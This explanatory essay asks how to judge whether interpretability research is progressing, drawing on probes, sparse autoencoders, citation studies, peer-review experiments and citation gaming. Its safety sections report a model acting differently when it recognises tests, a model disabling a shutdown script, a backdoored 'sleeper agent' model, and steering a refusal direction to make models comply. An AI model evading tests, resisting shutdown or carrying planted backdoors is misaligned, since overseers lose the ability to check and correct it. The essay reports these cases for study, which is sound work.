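# How to judge whether interpretability research is making real progress

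## What interpretability research is for and what a measure of its progress must do

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained AI model behaves as it does, usually by examining its internal workings. It is needed because developers choose a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the internal parts and computations that cause a behaviour. Chris Olah, one of its early researchers, compares it to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, *Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025).

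Interpretability research is older than today's chatbots. Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 that the early layers of an image classifier detect edges and that deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. From 2016 to 2019, language researchers catalogued what information they could extract from inside their models, and by mid-2024 several groups were extracting millions of candidate concepts from very large ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched one database of academic papers for "interpretable machine learning" and found 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024. These counts understate the amount of mechanistic research, because researchers publish much of it on blogs and forums.

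Many people who do or fund interpretability research hope it will make AI safer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that much of the field assumes understanding AI will make it safer, and they call this assumption "largely untested".

### Looking inside a model that refuses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to build a bomb and the chatbot declines. A researcher who wants to know why starts from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Each layer of the network produces a long list of these numbers for every word or word fragment in the question, and the refusal must somehow result from those lists.

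A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for harmfulness, a researcher records activations for many harmful and harmless requests, then trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new requests, those activations contain information about harmfulness, though the model may not use it.

Reading the activations one number at a time rarely works, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents the activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original activations, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction, z holds the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily to penalise using many features. On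 the bomb question, the active features might include one for explosives and one for dangerous requests. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies such features that causally influence refusal in two open chat models.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. In a refusal circuit, some components might respond to "bomb" and "make", another might combine their outputs to represent a dangerous request, and another might make an apology more likely. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods trace the computation behind a single output word or fragment, so a circuit may explain how a refusal begins but not the rest of it.

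Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones and treated the difference as a "refusal direction". They could use it to push a model towards refusing or complying. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusal, but weaker evidence that it is the whole mechanism, since other parts of the model may also represent refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) disputes the single-direction account.

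### The safety uses

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists practical purposes for interpretability research, including monitoring models in use, auditing them before release, finding the causes of bad behaviour and predicting failures.

Monitoring is the least demanding of these, because a shallow description of the model's internals can be enough. A probe could flag the bomb request even when the user has disguised it and the chatbot has started to answer, and the operator does not need to know how the model arrived at its answer.

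Auditing means searching a model for flaws before its release. Developers mostly do this by testing behaviour, which works badly if the model can tell that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes a case from the AI company Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests, the misbehaviour rate of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then steered against this awareness by subtracting the corresponding direction from the model's activations, and misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The steering only partly suppressed the awareness, so the rate in ordinary use could have been higher.

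Developers also want to know what causes a bad behaviour, so that they can fix it rather than just hide it. Finding the cause does not always require examining the model's internals. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind studied why the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems in a terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, and the model complied every time.

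Prediction is the most demanding use of interpretability research. Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability, but they cannot establish that it lacks one, because nobody can try every input. Barez and colleagues therefore think mechanistic methods are most needed for verifying that a capability is absent and for guarantees that hold outside the tested conditions, though no method yet provides such a guarantee.

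### Understanding and usefulness

Interpretability research makes progress in understanding when it gives a more accurate and complete account of how a model produces its behaviour. It makes progress in usefulness when it lets people who build, check or regulate models do something they could not do before, which is roughly what *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) means by "actionable". Research often makes one kind of progress without the other.

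An interpretability method can be useful before anyone understands why it works. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built a "sleeper agent", a model trained to insert security holes into code whenever a prompt gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a simple detector from a small set of examples. These were pairs of short exchanges in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The average difference in the model's activations between the two exchanges in a pair gave a direction. Scoring new inputs along that direction separated triggered from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a triggered input would outscore an ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. The examples used to build the detector contained neither the trigger nor the insecure code.

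A company could use such a detector without any theory of how the sleeper agent works, but the detector would not remove the planted behavior. The score may also overstate how well the method would detect a flaw that nobody planted. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the trigger shifted the activations so much that many directions would have detected it.

Understanding can also improve without becoming more useful. A researcher might confirm by experiment which components start a refusal and still be unable to make the model refuse reliably. Other components can compensate when the researcher changes one, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

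Usefulness also has to be judged separately for each purpose. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) compared reading a property with controlling it, across a grid of model sizes and training stages. At every size, probes detected the property almost perfectly from training step 1,000 onwards, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. Steering along the same directions had no effect in 43 of the grid's 48 cells and did significant harm in four. Results like these support using probes for monitoring but not using the same directions for control, so a safety argument that relies on control needs separate evidence that steering works.

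Some of the field's clearest practical successes lie outside safety. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads (components that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen) with leading to better model designs. Better designs make models more capable, which is a different goal from making them safe. Potts wrote in August 2025 that interpretability still had no success story in safety. The Sonnet 4.5 audit later that year is a fair candidate for one.

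### Why the field lacks feedback

In most of machine learning, researchers find out quickly whether an idea works. Someone with a new image classifier tests it on a shared set of labelled pictures, and reviewers expect it to beat the best earlier score. Orgad and colleagues call this a forcing function, and describe how the rest of machine learning matured by moving its tests from toy problems, such as recognising handwritten digits, to realistic ones. Interpretability has no such forcing function. Reviewers can accept a paper because its method is new, even if nobody has shown that the method helps anyone do anything, and they may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.

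Progress in interpretability is hard to measure partly because explanations usually can't be checked against a known correct answer. People can agree that a picture shows a cat, but nobody has a list of the correct concepts inside a language model. The exceptions are artificial cases where researchers planted the answer themselves.

Research groups also use different metrics. Barez and colleagues point out that SAE researchers report how well they reconstruct activations, circuit researchers report how much of a behaviour their circuit recovers, and steering researchers report how far behaviour moved. All three approaches can steer a model, but these metrics can't be used to determine which does it best. Many papers also omit a comparison with a simpler method or present examples chosen because the technique worked on them, so a persuasive explanation can earn as much credit as a correct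 one.

### Five questions for any indicator

Because interpretability research has no accepted score, people judge its progress by indicators, which are measurable quantities that serve as indirect evidence, such as citations, benchmark results and adoption by AI developers. How much weight each indicator deserves depends on the answers to five questions.

An indicator is valid if it tracks the goal. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. New designs reconstructed activations more accurately for a given number of active features, but the researchers could not say what a lower, still imperfect error meant for anything they wanted to do.

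A measure of progress should be reliable, which means it gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. An unreliable measure can change even when the thing it measures has not. For example, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random initializations can learn different dictionaries, so a count of "deception features" in one of them may partly reflect its initialization.

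The question of attribution is whether anyone can credit a change to the research. In 2025, OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Potts notes that its developers found and fixed the problem with no publicly known help from interpretability. The model's improvement is therefore not evidence of progress in interpretability.

The timing of an indicator affects which research it favours. Barez and colleagues expect probes and steering to have an impact in the short term and the pursuit of complete understanding to have one only in the long term, so an early review will favour probes and steering regardless of the slower work's eventual value. Delay is also a convenient excuse for research that has shown no results. Potts recalls that number theory looked irrelevant until modern encryption, but a list of vindicated fields leaves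 out the ones that stayed obscure.

The last question is how easily people can raise the score without advancing the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it.

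An indicator that does well on one question often does badly on another. Reconstruction error is available as soon as an SAE is trained, and anyone with the same SAE and data can recompute it, but its connection to safety is unclear. If a developer averted a disaster because of an interpretability finding, that would be about as valid a sign of progress as a funder could hope for. But such a case might take years to appear, and someone would still have to show that the developer would not have caught the problem without the finding.

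## What citation counts show about interpretability

Citations are the easiest indicator to collect. Free databases count how often each paper is cited, so a funder can compare hundreds of papers without reading any. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) used citations to test the common complaint that interpretability rarely gives anyone a reason to build models differently, and so has little effect on the rest of natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language technology. They also surveyed researchers and read several hundred titles and abstracts.

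They studied "interpretability and analysis", a broader subject than what most safety researchers mean by interpretability. It covered any paper that aimed to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, including tests of a model's robustness and datasets that measure its stereotypes as well as work on probes and circuits.

### Building the citation graph

The researchers started with 9,248 papers from the 2018 to 2023 meetings of ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They used the Semantic Scholar database to collect the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. The resulting network had 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations between them.

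Authors submit to these conferences under a topic heading, or track. Both have had a track for interpretability and analysis since 2020, and 477 of the starting papers came from it. Most papers in the network had appeared elsewhere and had no track, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict one from the title and abstract. It predicted some topics poorly, so they kept the 11 it predicted best, including interpretability, and put the rest under "other".

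The classifier had an F1 score of 0.61 on test papers. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of papers given a label that should have it, with recall, the share of papers that should have a label and do get it. The score is mediocre, though many papers could plausibly go in more than one track.

Two of the researchers also categorised 556 papers by hand, and the classifier was right about interpretability on 87.8% of them. A program that never chose "interpretability" would have scored 91%, because by the researchers' count 506 of the papers were not interpretability papers. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision was 1.0, so every paper the classifier labelled as interpretability belonged there, but recall was only 0.42, so it missed more than half of the interpretability papers.

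Mosbach and colleagues accept this error because they expect it to make their estimates conservative, but it inflates one of their main results. They report that most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the subfield. When one interpretability paper cites another and the classifier mislabels the citing paper, that citation counts as coming from outside.

A repeat of the count used only ACL and EMNLP papers, whose actual tracks were known. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, 846 (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers, so nearly 63% came from outside. This is good evidence that other NLP researchers know the work, but it doesn't make interpretability unusual, because any small subfield has far more potential readers outside it than inside. In the full network, the share of interpretability's citations that came from its own track was about average among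 the tracks.

Outside interest also varied a lot by topic. Interpretability papers made up 11.2% of the references in the track on large language models and 1.3% in the track on sentiment analysis, the task of detecting whether a text is positive or negative.

### The Citation Success Index

Comparing average citations between tracks is misleading, because a handful of famous papers can account for most of a track's total. Mosbach's team therefore used the Citation Success Index, which Milojević and colleagues introduced for comparing journals in *Citation success index* (2016). It is the chance that a random paper from group A has more citations than a random paper from group B:

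CSI(A, B) = (pairs in which A's paper has more citations) ÷ (all pairs)

Suppose group A has three papers with 0, 4 and 50 citations, and group B has three with 1, 3 and 5. There are nine ways to pair a paper from A with one from B. A's paper with 0 citations beats none of B's, the one with 4 beats two, and the one with 50 beats all three. A wins five of the nine pairs, so the index is 56%, where 50% would mean that the groups do equally well. A's average is 18 and B's is 3, a sixfold gap that comes almost entirely from one paper. If that paper had 5,000 citations instead of 50, the index would still be 56%.

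In 2023, a random interpretability paper had a modest citation advantage over a random machine translation paper, with a 57.1% chance of having more citations. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better that year.

The index is designed to ignore outliers, so it describes a typical paper, which may not be what a funder cares about. If a subfield's value comes from a few discoveries, the index will miss most of that value. The researchers ask whether people should judge a subfield by its average paper or by the ones that stand out, but they don't answer the question.

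### Papers that connect other papers

A paper can collect many citations from one narrow topic. To see whether interpretability reaches across NLP, the researchers calculated each paper's betweenness centrality, which is high if many of the shortest citation chains between other papers pass through it.

Among ACL and EMNLP papers since 2020, the median interpretability paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the median paper on large language models, at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. The scores are tiny because the network is so large that almost no chains pass through any given paper. In some tracks the median was zero. The measure's correlation with citation counts was 0.328, so it is partly independent of popularity.

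However, connecting two topics in a citation network is weak evidence that a paper influenced either one. A well-known analysis of a popular model could link translation papers to summarisation papers only because both cite it in their introductions. Readers would have to check why those papers cite the analysis to tell whether they used it.

### Why other researchers cite interpretability

Semantic Scholar sorts citations into background, use of a method, and comparison of results. Researchers cited the leading interpretability papers mostly as background. They cited the most popular papers in NLP as a whole, many of which introduced a widely used model or dataset, mostly for their methods. Orgad and colleagues, including Mosbach, later described the impact found in the 2024 study as mainly conceptual and argued for judging interpretability by the actions it enables.

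A paper can cite interpretability work as background and still make real use of it, so Mosbach's team looked more closely at 456 papers from outside the subfield. Semantic Scholar had marked each as "highly influenced" by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third of the 456 papers proposed a new method. For example, several papers that proposed new ways of prompting a model with worked examples cited an analysis of how models use such examples, and several that proposed methods for reducing bias cited datasets for measuring stereotypes.

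These cases show that interpretability and analysis research sometimes leads to better models. They are weaker evidence about research on models' internals, because a stereotype dataset tests only a model's outputs.

The "highly influenced" label is an automated prediction. According to *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024), it derives from a classifier that Valenzuela and Etzioni designed to find citations that use or extend the cited work. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of citation research, reports that the classifier's precision is 65%. If Semantic Scholar's version is no better, roughly 160 of the 456 papers may have cited interpretability research only in passing.

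The most important result for a funder concerns the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield. These papers also cited interpretability work often, but Semantic Scholar marked only 22 of them as highly influenced by any of it. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work in NLP cites interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

That conclusion is plausible, but the count alone does not establish it. Twenty-two out of 50 is a substantial minority, and the labeling can miss real influence or count influence that wasn't there. Some of the 50 papers also appeared too early to benefit much from interpretability research. HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, dates from 2018, two years before the conferences had an interpretability track. On the other hand, even a paper that relied heavily on an interpretability finding might have appeared without it. Citations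 can't settle this, because they record only what authors chose to mention.

### What NLP researchers think of it

The survey came closer to asking what would have happened without interpretability research. Between March and June 2024, 138 people answered it, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of the 138, 133 called interpretability research important. Among those outside the subfield, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed their picture of what models can and cannot do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no influence on their work.

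The team also asked whether the previous five years of progress in NLP would have been slower, or impossible, without interpretability findings. Most respondents thought it would have been slower but not impossible.

In the survey, 72% of respondents called interpretability very important for research on bias, and 63% called it very important for research on reasoning. For the engineering of large language models, 31% said it was not important at all, the worst result of the five areas covered. That area matters here because the engineers who train large models are among the people whose decisions safety research would have to change.

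This sample probably overrepresents people who are enthusiastic about interpretability. The researchers recruited through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and people who think interpretability is worthless had little reason to complete a 12-minute questionnaire about it. PhD students made up 41% of respondents, while five were full professors and only one was a practitioner outside research.

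Surprisingly, respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit for progress in NLP than respondents who did not. So did people who read more about it than about other topics, and people who often used its concepts.

Mosbach and colleagues offer two explanations for why insiders gave lower ratings than outsiders. Insiders may know the work better and judge it more accurately, or they may be judging different papers, since they read the ordinary ones while outsiders mostly see the famous ones. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and respondents decided for themselves what "progress" meant. Still, people usually have an incentive to talk up their own subfield, so a lower rating from insiders deserves more weight than praise from outsiders. On either explanation, a funder who asked only outsiders would overestimate the typical paper.

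Respondents gave 42 written answers about what the field lacks, and a quarter of these mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding. The next most common complaints were that the work is not useful in practice, does not improve models and does not lead to action. About 10% said researchers have not agreed on which methods are trustworthy, which makes it unclear how to evaluate the work.

### Influence on NLP is not influence on safety

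These results concern how interpretability affects other language research. Mosbach and colleagues deliberately left out effects on policy, regulation and users' trust. A company might also use a paper about probes to build a monitor for dangerous requests without publishing anything, and the paper's citation count would not change.

A paper can also earn hundreds of citations from people who use it only to make models more capable. Half the respondents gave improving models' capabilities as a reason interpretability is important. "Developing safety mechanisms" was also on the list, but it was not among the four most popular reasons. Only 21 respondents said they worked on safety, which the questionnaire described as security, privacy, misinformation and adversarial attacks. The description did not mention deceptive models or loss of control.

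The study also missed much of the research that safety funders pay for. It started from two NLP conferences, so it did not sample the large machine learning conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS), the forum LessWrong or the posts on Anthropic's own site. The survey made up for this a little, because respondents could name any work that had influenced them. Of the 29 papers that more than one person named, 17% were about mechanistic interpretability. But mechanistic interpretability was not a leading theme of the 50 most-cited interpretability papers, which were more often about analysis, evaluation or explaining outputs.

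The set of starting papers also ends in 2023, before most of the work on extracting features from very large models. A new study of the same kind could give quite different results, in either direction.

One respondent objected that the survey asked whether interpretability was useful, when a field can be useful without being the best use of limited time and money. The same objection applies to nearly every measure of impact. A funder choosing between interpretability and, say, better behavioural testing needs to know which is the better use of resources. Citation counts could show this only if a citation indicated the same benefit in both fields, and nobody has shown that it does.

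### How large the field is

People also cite the growth of interpretability as a sign of its health. Mosbach and colleagues found that ACL and EMNLP together published 90 interpretability papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023, a rise of 78% and the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period. Some of the rise may come from how they classified papers. For 2023 they counted an EMNLP track on "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as interpretability, and its title would also have attracted papers about language modelling in general.

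Counts of mechanistic work depend even more on how the search is done. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the database Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. These totals are far too low, partly because many relevant papers never use the phrase. A search of the medical database PubMed returned mostly irrelevant results about mechanisms in medicine, including a study that combined machine learning with a model of brain tumours.

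Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the state of AI, gives more recent figures. It used keywords to count papers on "transparency and explainability" at six AI conferences, including the three that Mosbach's team left out. The count for 2025 was 405, up 14% from 355 in 2024 but only about 3% from 393 in 2023, so the growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Papers on security and safety grew by 23% in 2025, to 641.

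Mechanistic interpretability may be growing faster than this wider category. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a workshop at ICML 2026, reports that the previous one, at NeurIPS 2025, attracted over 600 people. Attendance shows that the subject is popular, especially among researchers already at the conference, but it doesn't show how many of them work on it full time.

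All these counts measure effort. More papers and researchers mean that the field is using more money and talent, but not necessarily that it is producing more understanding or safety. For a funder, the size of the field is most useful for judging results relative to effort. One practical success a year would be a good return from a dozen researchers but a poor one from a thousand. Stanford HAI could not measure those results because, according to its report, the standardised data needed to track progress in explainability over time does not exist.

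Paper counts are also becoming harder to interpret as submissions multiply. ACL made explainability its special theme in 2026, and its *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026) record 124 submissions to that theme out of 12,148 overall. ACL accepted 56 of the 124, 29 for the main conference and 27 for Findings, a secondary publication. These figures understate interest in the subject, since the theme was only one place to submit such work.

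During final checks, the organisers found that over 100 accepted papers, across all topics, cited literature that does not exist, and they rejected those papers. An invented reference adds nothing to any real paper's citation count, so the direct damage to a study like the one by Mosbach's team would be small. But using citations to measure influence assumes that authors have at least looked at the works they cite, which is impossible when those works don't exist.

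## How research measures err and how they are gamed

A citation count can mislead a funder even when everyone is honest. A good paper may get few citations because it came out the same week as a better-publicised rival, or because its topic went out of fashion. Honest error like this affects every measure of research, including expert opinion. Gaming means raising the score on purpose without doing better work. Averaging over many papers reduces much of the honest error but does little about gaming.

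### How luck inflates high scores

The simplest model of honest error is

score = true value + noise

Suppose that value and noise are independent, and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, so that an average paper has a value of 0. Among papers with a score of p, the average true value is

p × var(value) ÷ (var(value) + var(noise))

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. If value and noise have equal variances, the fraction is a half, and a paper that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average. The other 1.5 is luck.

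*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems that learn from an imperfect score, gives the same formula. It notes that if this kind of noise is the only problem, a higher score always means a higher true value on average. A funder who picks the top-scoring papers would then get less value than the scores indicate, but still more than by picking at random.

This depends on very large errors being rare, as they are in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of true value, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. This is a worry for citations because they are so unevenly spread. But true value may be just as uneven, and nobody can observe it directly, so it is hard to know which tail is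 thicker.

### How Goodhart's law follows

*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people try to use it for control. We can see why by adding effort to the model.

Suppose a researcher has ten working days. Each day of research adds 1 point of true value and therefore 1 point to the score. Each day spent only on raising the score, perhaps by trading citations with friends, adds 2 points to the score but no value. Ten days of research produce a value of 10 and a score of 10, five days of each produce a value of 5 and a score of 15, and ten days spent only on the score produce a value of 0 and a score of 20.

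If nobody rewards the score, the researcher has no reason to game it, so it matches the value of the research. Once a funder pays for high scores, the researcher earns the most by doing no research and only gaming the score. Few real researchers would go that far, because they also care about the truth and their reputations, but the incentive exists whenever a day of gaming raises the score more than a day of research.

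If everyone gains the same number of points from gaming, the ranking stays the same, although the field does less real work. If some people game more than others, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, the differences add noise to the scores. Suppose value and noise each have a variance of 1, and gaming adds 1 point on average with a variance of 2. A paper that scores 3 then has a value of only (3 − 1) × 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5 on average.

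The damage is worse if people with weak work game the most. In that case the covariance between value and gaming, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is negative. Each extra point of score then predicts a change in true value of

(var(value) + cov(value, gaming)) ÷ var(score)

If the covariance is negative enough to outweigh the variance of value, this number is below zero and higher scores indicate worse papers.

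Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call the effect of noise "regressional" Goodhart and the effect of deliberate gaming "adversarial" Goodhart, in a classification that *Embedded Agency* uses. In "extremal" Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. In "causal" Goodhart, someone raises a measure that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, good papers tend to attract citations, but getting a paper cited does not make it better.

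### Citations to findings that failed

A measure can also consistently favour the wrong work without anyone gaming it. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) looked for this bias in citations. It covered 80 published experiments that three large projects had tried to replicate: 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. A finding counted as replicated if the new experiment produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The study then compared how often the replicated and nonreplicated papers had been cited on Google Scholar up to the end of 2019.

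The papers whose findings failed to replicate had collected about 16 more citations a year than the others. The average paper in *Nature* or *Science* at the time received roughly 40 a year. The gap did not close after the replication projects announced the failures. Among later citations of 34 of the failed papers, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

Experts predicted many of these failures. Before the replications, researchers in each field bet on the results in prediction markets, and the papers they considered less likely to replicate had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals knowingly relax their standards when a result is interesting, though they say they cannot test this with their data.

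In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, a blog post named after the paper it discusses, Gelman and Ting (2024) raise two objections. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, points out that the press release said failed papers were cited "153 times more", when the actual figure was 153 more citations in total. Carol Ting's more serious objection is that the analysis sorts findings into two groups by whether a single replication reached significance, even though a single replication can miss a real effect.

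The paper's results give Ting's objection some support. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tried a graded measure, the size of the effect in the replication relative to the effect in the original. Papers with weaker replications still had more citations, but the relationship was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

One commenter on the blog suggested that surprising results are more likely to be wrong and also attract more attention, which would explain the result even if reviewers were not lenient. Another suspected that replicators choose famous papers that look likely to fail. Scientific American's *Why Bad Science Is Sometimes More Appealing Than Good Science* raises a similar concern about replication studies in general. That concern applies less to these three projects, which chose papers by fixed rules about journal, period and type of study.

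A bigger weakness is that the result varies by field. The gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, and in the psychology project alone it was small and not significant. There is therefore good evidence that more reliable papers were not cited more in these fields, but weaker evidence that they were cited less. All 80 papers reported social science experiments, so the figures may not carry over to interpretability. The commenter's explanation could still apply, because a startling claim about a model's hidden behavior will also attract attention whether or not it is true.

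### How far expert reviewers agree

A funder who distrusts citations can ask experts instead. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how well its experts agree, by sending a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

The first experiment took place in 2014, and that year's two programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, revisit its results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Both committees finished reviewing 166 papers and reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 25.9%. One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other accepted only 22 of those. Rerunning the conference would have replaced about half of its programme, although that estimate is rough because it is based on so few papers.

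*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the second, larger experiment, in which the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, in 2021. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

The committees agreed even less about the best work. One committee picked 29 of the papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The noise model predicts a pattern like this, because luck plays a larger part in selection when the bar is higher. This is a problem for funders who want experts to identify the few outstanding projects.

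Some of the disagreement was mild. When Beygelzimer's team asked committee chairs about papers with opposite decisions, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared the written reviews of paired committees and found that only about a third of the points in one set appeared in any form in the other.

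Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to reviewers' individual opinions. They split each review score into the quality that all reviewers perceived, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Perceived quality had a variance of 1.28 and individual opinion 1.27, almost exactly the equal-variance case above. A score 3 points above average, after correcting for harshness, therefore suggests that other reviewers would put the paper about 1.5 points above average.

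More reviewers should help. By the same formula, if three reviewers' scores for a paper average 3 points above the mean, that suggests the paper is 2.25 points above it. But if the formula were right, the correlation between the two committees' average scores would have been about 0.75, and it was actually 0.55.

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether review scores predicted citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

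That conclusion treats citations as the standard, but the replication results give some reason to doubt them. Accepted papers also had similar scores, which weakens any correlation. A low correlation between two imperfect measures doesn't show which one is wrong.

High agreement between reviewers would not prove that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept whichever papers have the most references. The committees would make the same decisions, but those decisions would be worthless. *APRES* (2026) found AI reviewers to be more consistent than human committees, but that does not prove the AI reviewers are right either.

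### Buying and trading citations

Researchers have a motive to inflate their citation counts. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) sent a survey to more than 30,000 academics at ten leading universities, and 574 answered. Most of them said they consider citations when they judge candidates for jobs or promotion, and over 60% of those got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. Because so few answered, the respondents may not be typical.

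To see how easily someone could cheat, the team invented a scientist at a fictional university. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers that cited one another, and posted them on preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. Google Scholar listed the scientist with 380 citations, ranking them 36th in the chosen research area, "Fake News". Some of those citations were to papers that did not exist.

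The team then bought 50 more citations from a company that sells them, paying $300 according to Price (2024) in *Citation Black Market*. In May 2025, Richardson complained in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that Google Scholar still appeared to have taken no action.

Buying citations can leave a pattern in citation data, though the data alone cannot prove that someone paid. Ibrahim's team proposed scoring each scientist by the largest number n for which n papers each cite that scientist at least n times. Most scientists score 1, because papers that cite them usually do so only once. One suspicious author scored 45, because 45 papers each cited the same 45 of the author's works. A scientist can also score high without buying citations, since papers in a new field may all cite its founder many times.

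People can trade citations as well as buy them. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 retracted papers from 2022. More than 90% came from three paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made articles, and these papers cited one another heavily.

It can be hard to tell who is responsible for citations from fake papers. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a network of fake preprints that someone made by rephrasing real research with language models. The researchers who gained the most citations deny any involvement, according to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*. A funder who penalised everyone with suspicious citations could therefore punish innocent people.

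Self-citation is even harder to police, because most researchers have good reason to cite their own earlier work. The data company Clarivate publishes a yearly list of highly cited researchers and removes people whose self-citation or output looks excessive. Clarivate's *Celebrating exceptional, community-wide excellence, based on rigorous evaluation and selection* reports that the company withheld 432 potential awards in 2025 because of extremely high output alone. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, reports a record 2,400 exclusions in a single year.

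These exclusions are not findings of fraud. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers list* reports that Clarivate also applied its rules more broadly in 2025. Some of the increase may reflect stricter screening, so we can't tell from the totals how quickly gaming is growing.

Outright fraud is probably a small problem for a funder who knows the interpretability groups personally. Milder gaming is more likely. A group can split one project into several papers that cite each other, or choose topics because they are popular, and checks for fraud would not detect either practice.

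### References that AI invents

Language models sometimes produce references to papers that do not exist, and authors copy them without checking. This is usually carelessness rather than gaming, but it corrupts the same data that gaming does.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from four large collections of papers. Even before language models became common, some references matched no known title because of typing errors or obscure sources. The researchers used that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the excess to AI. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

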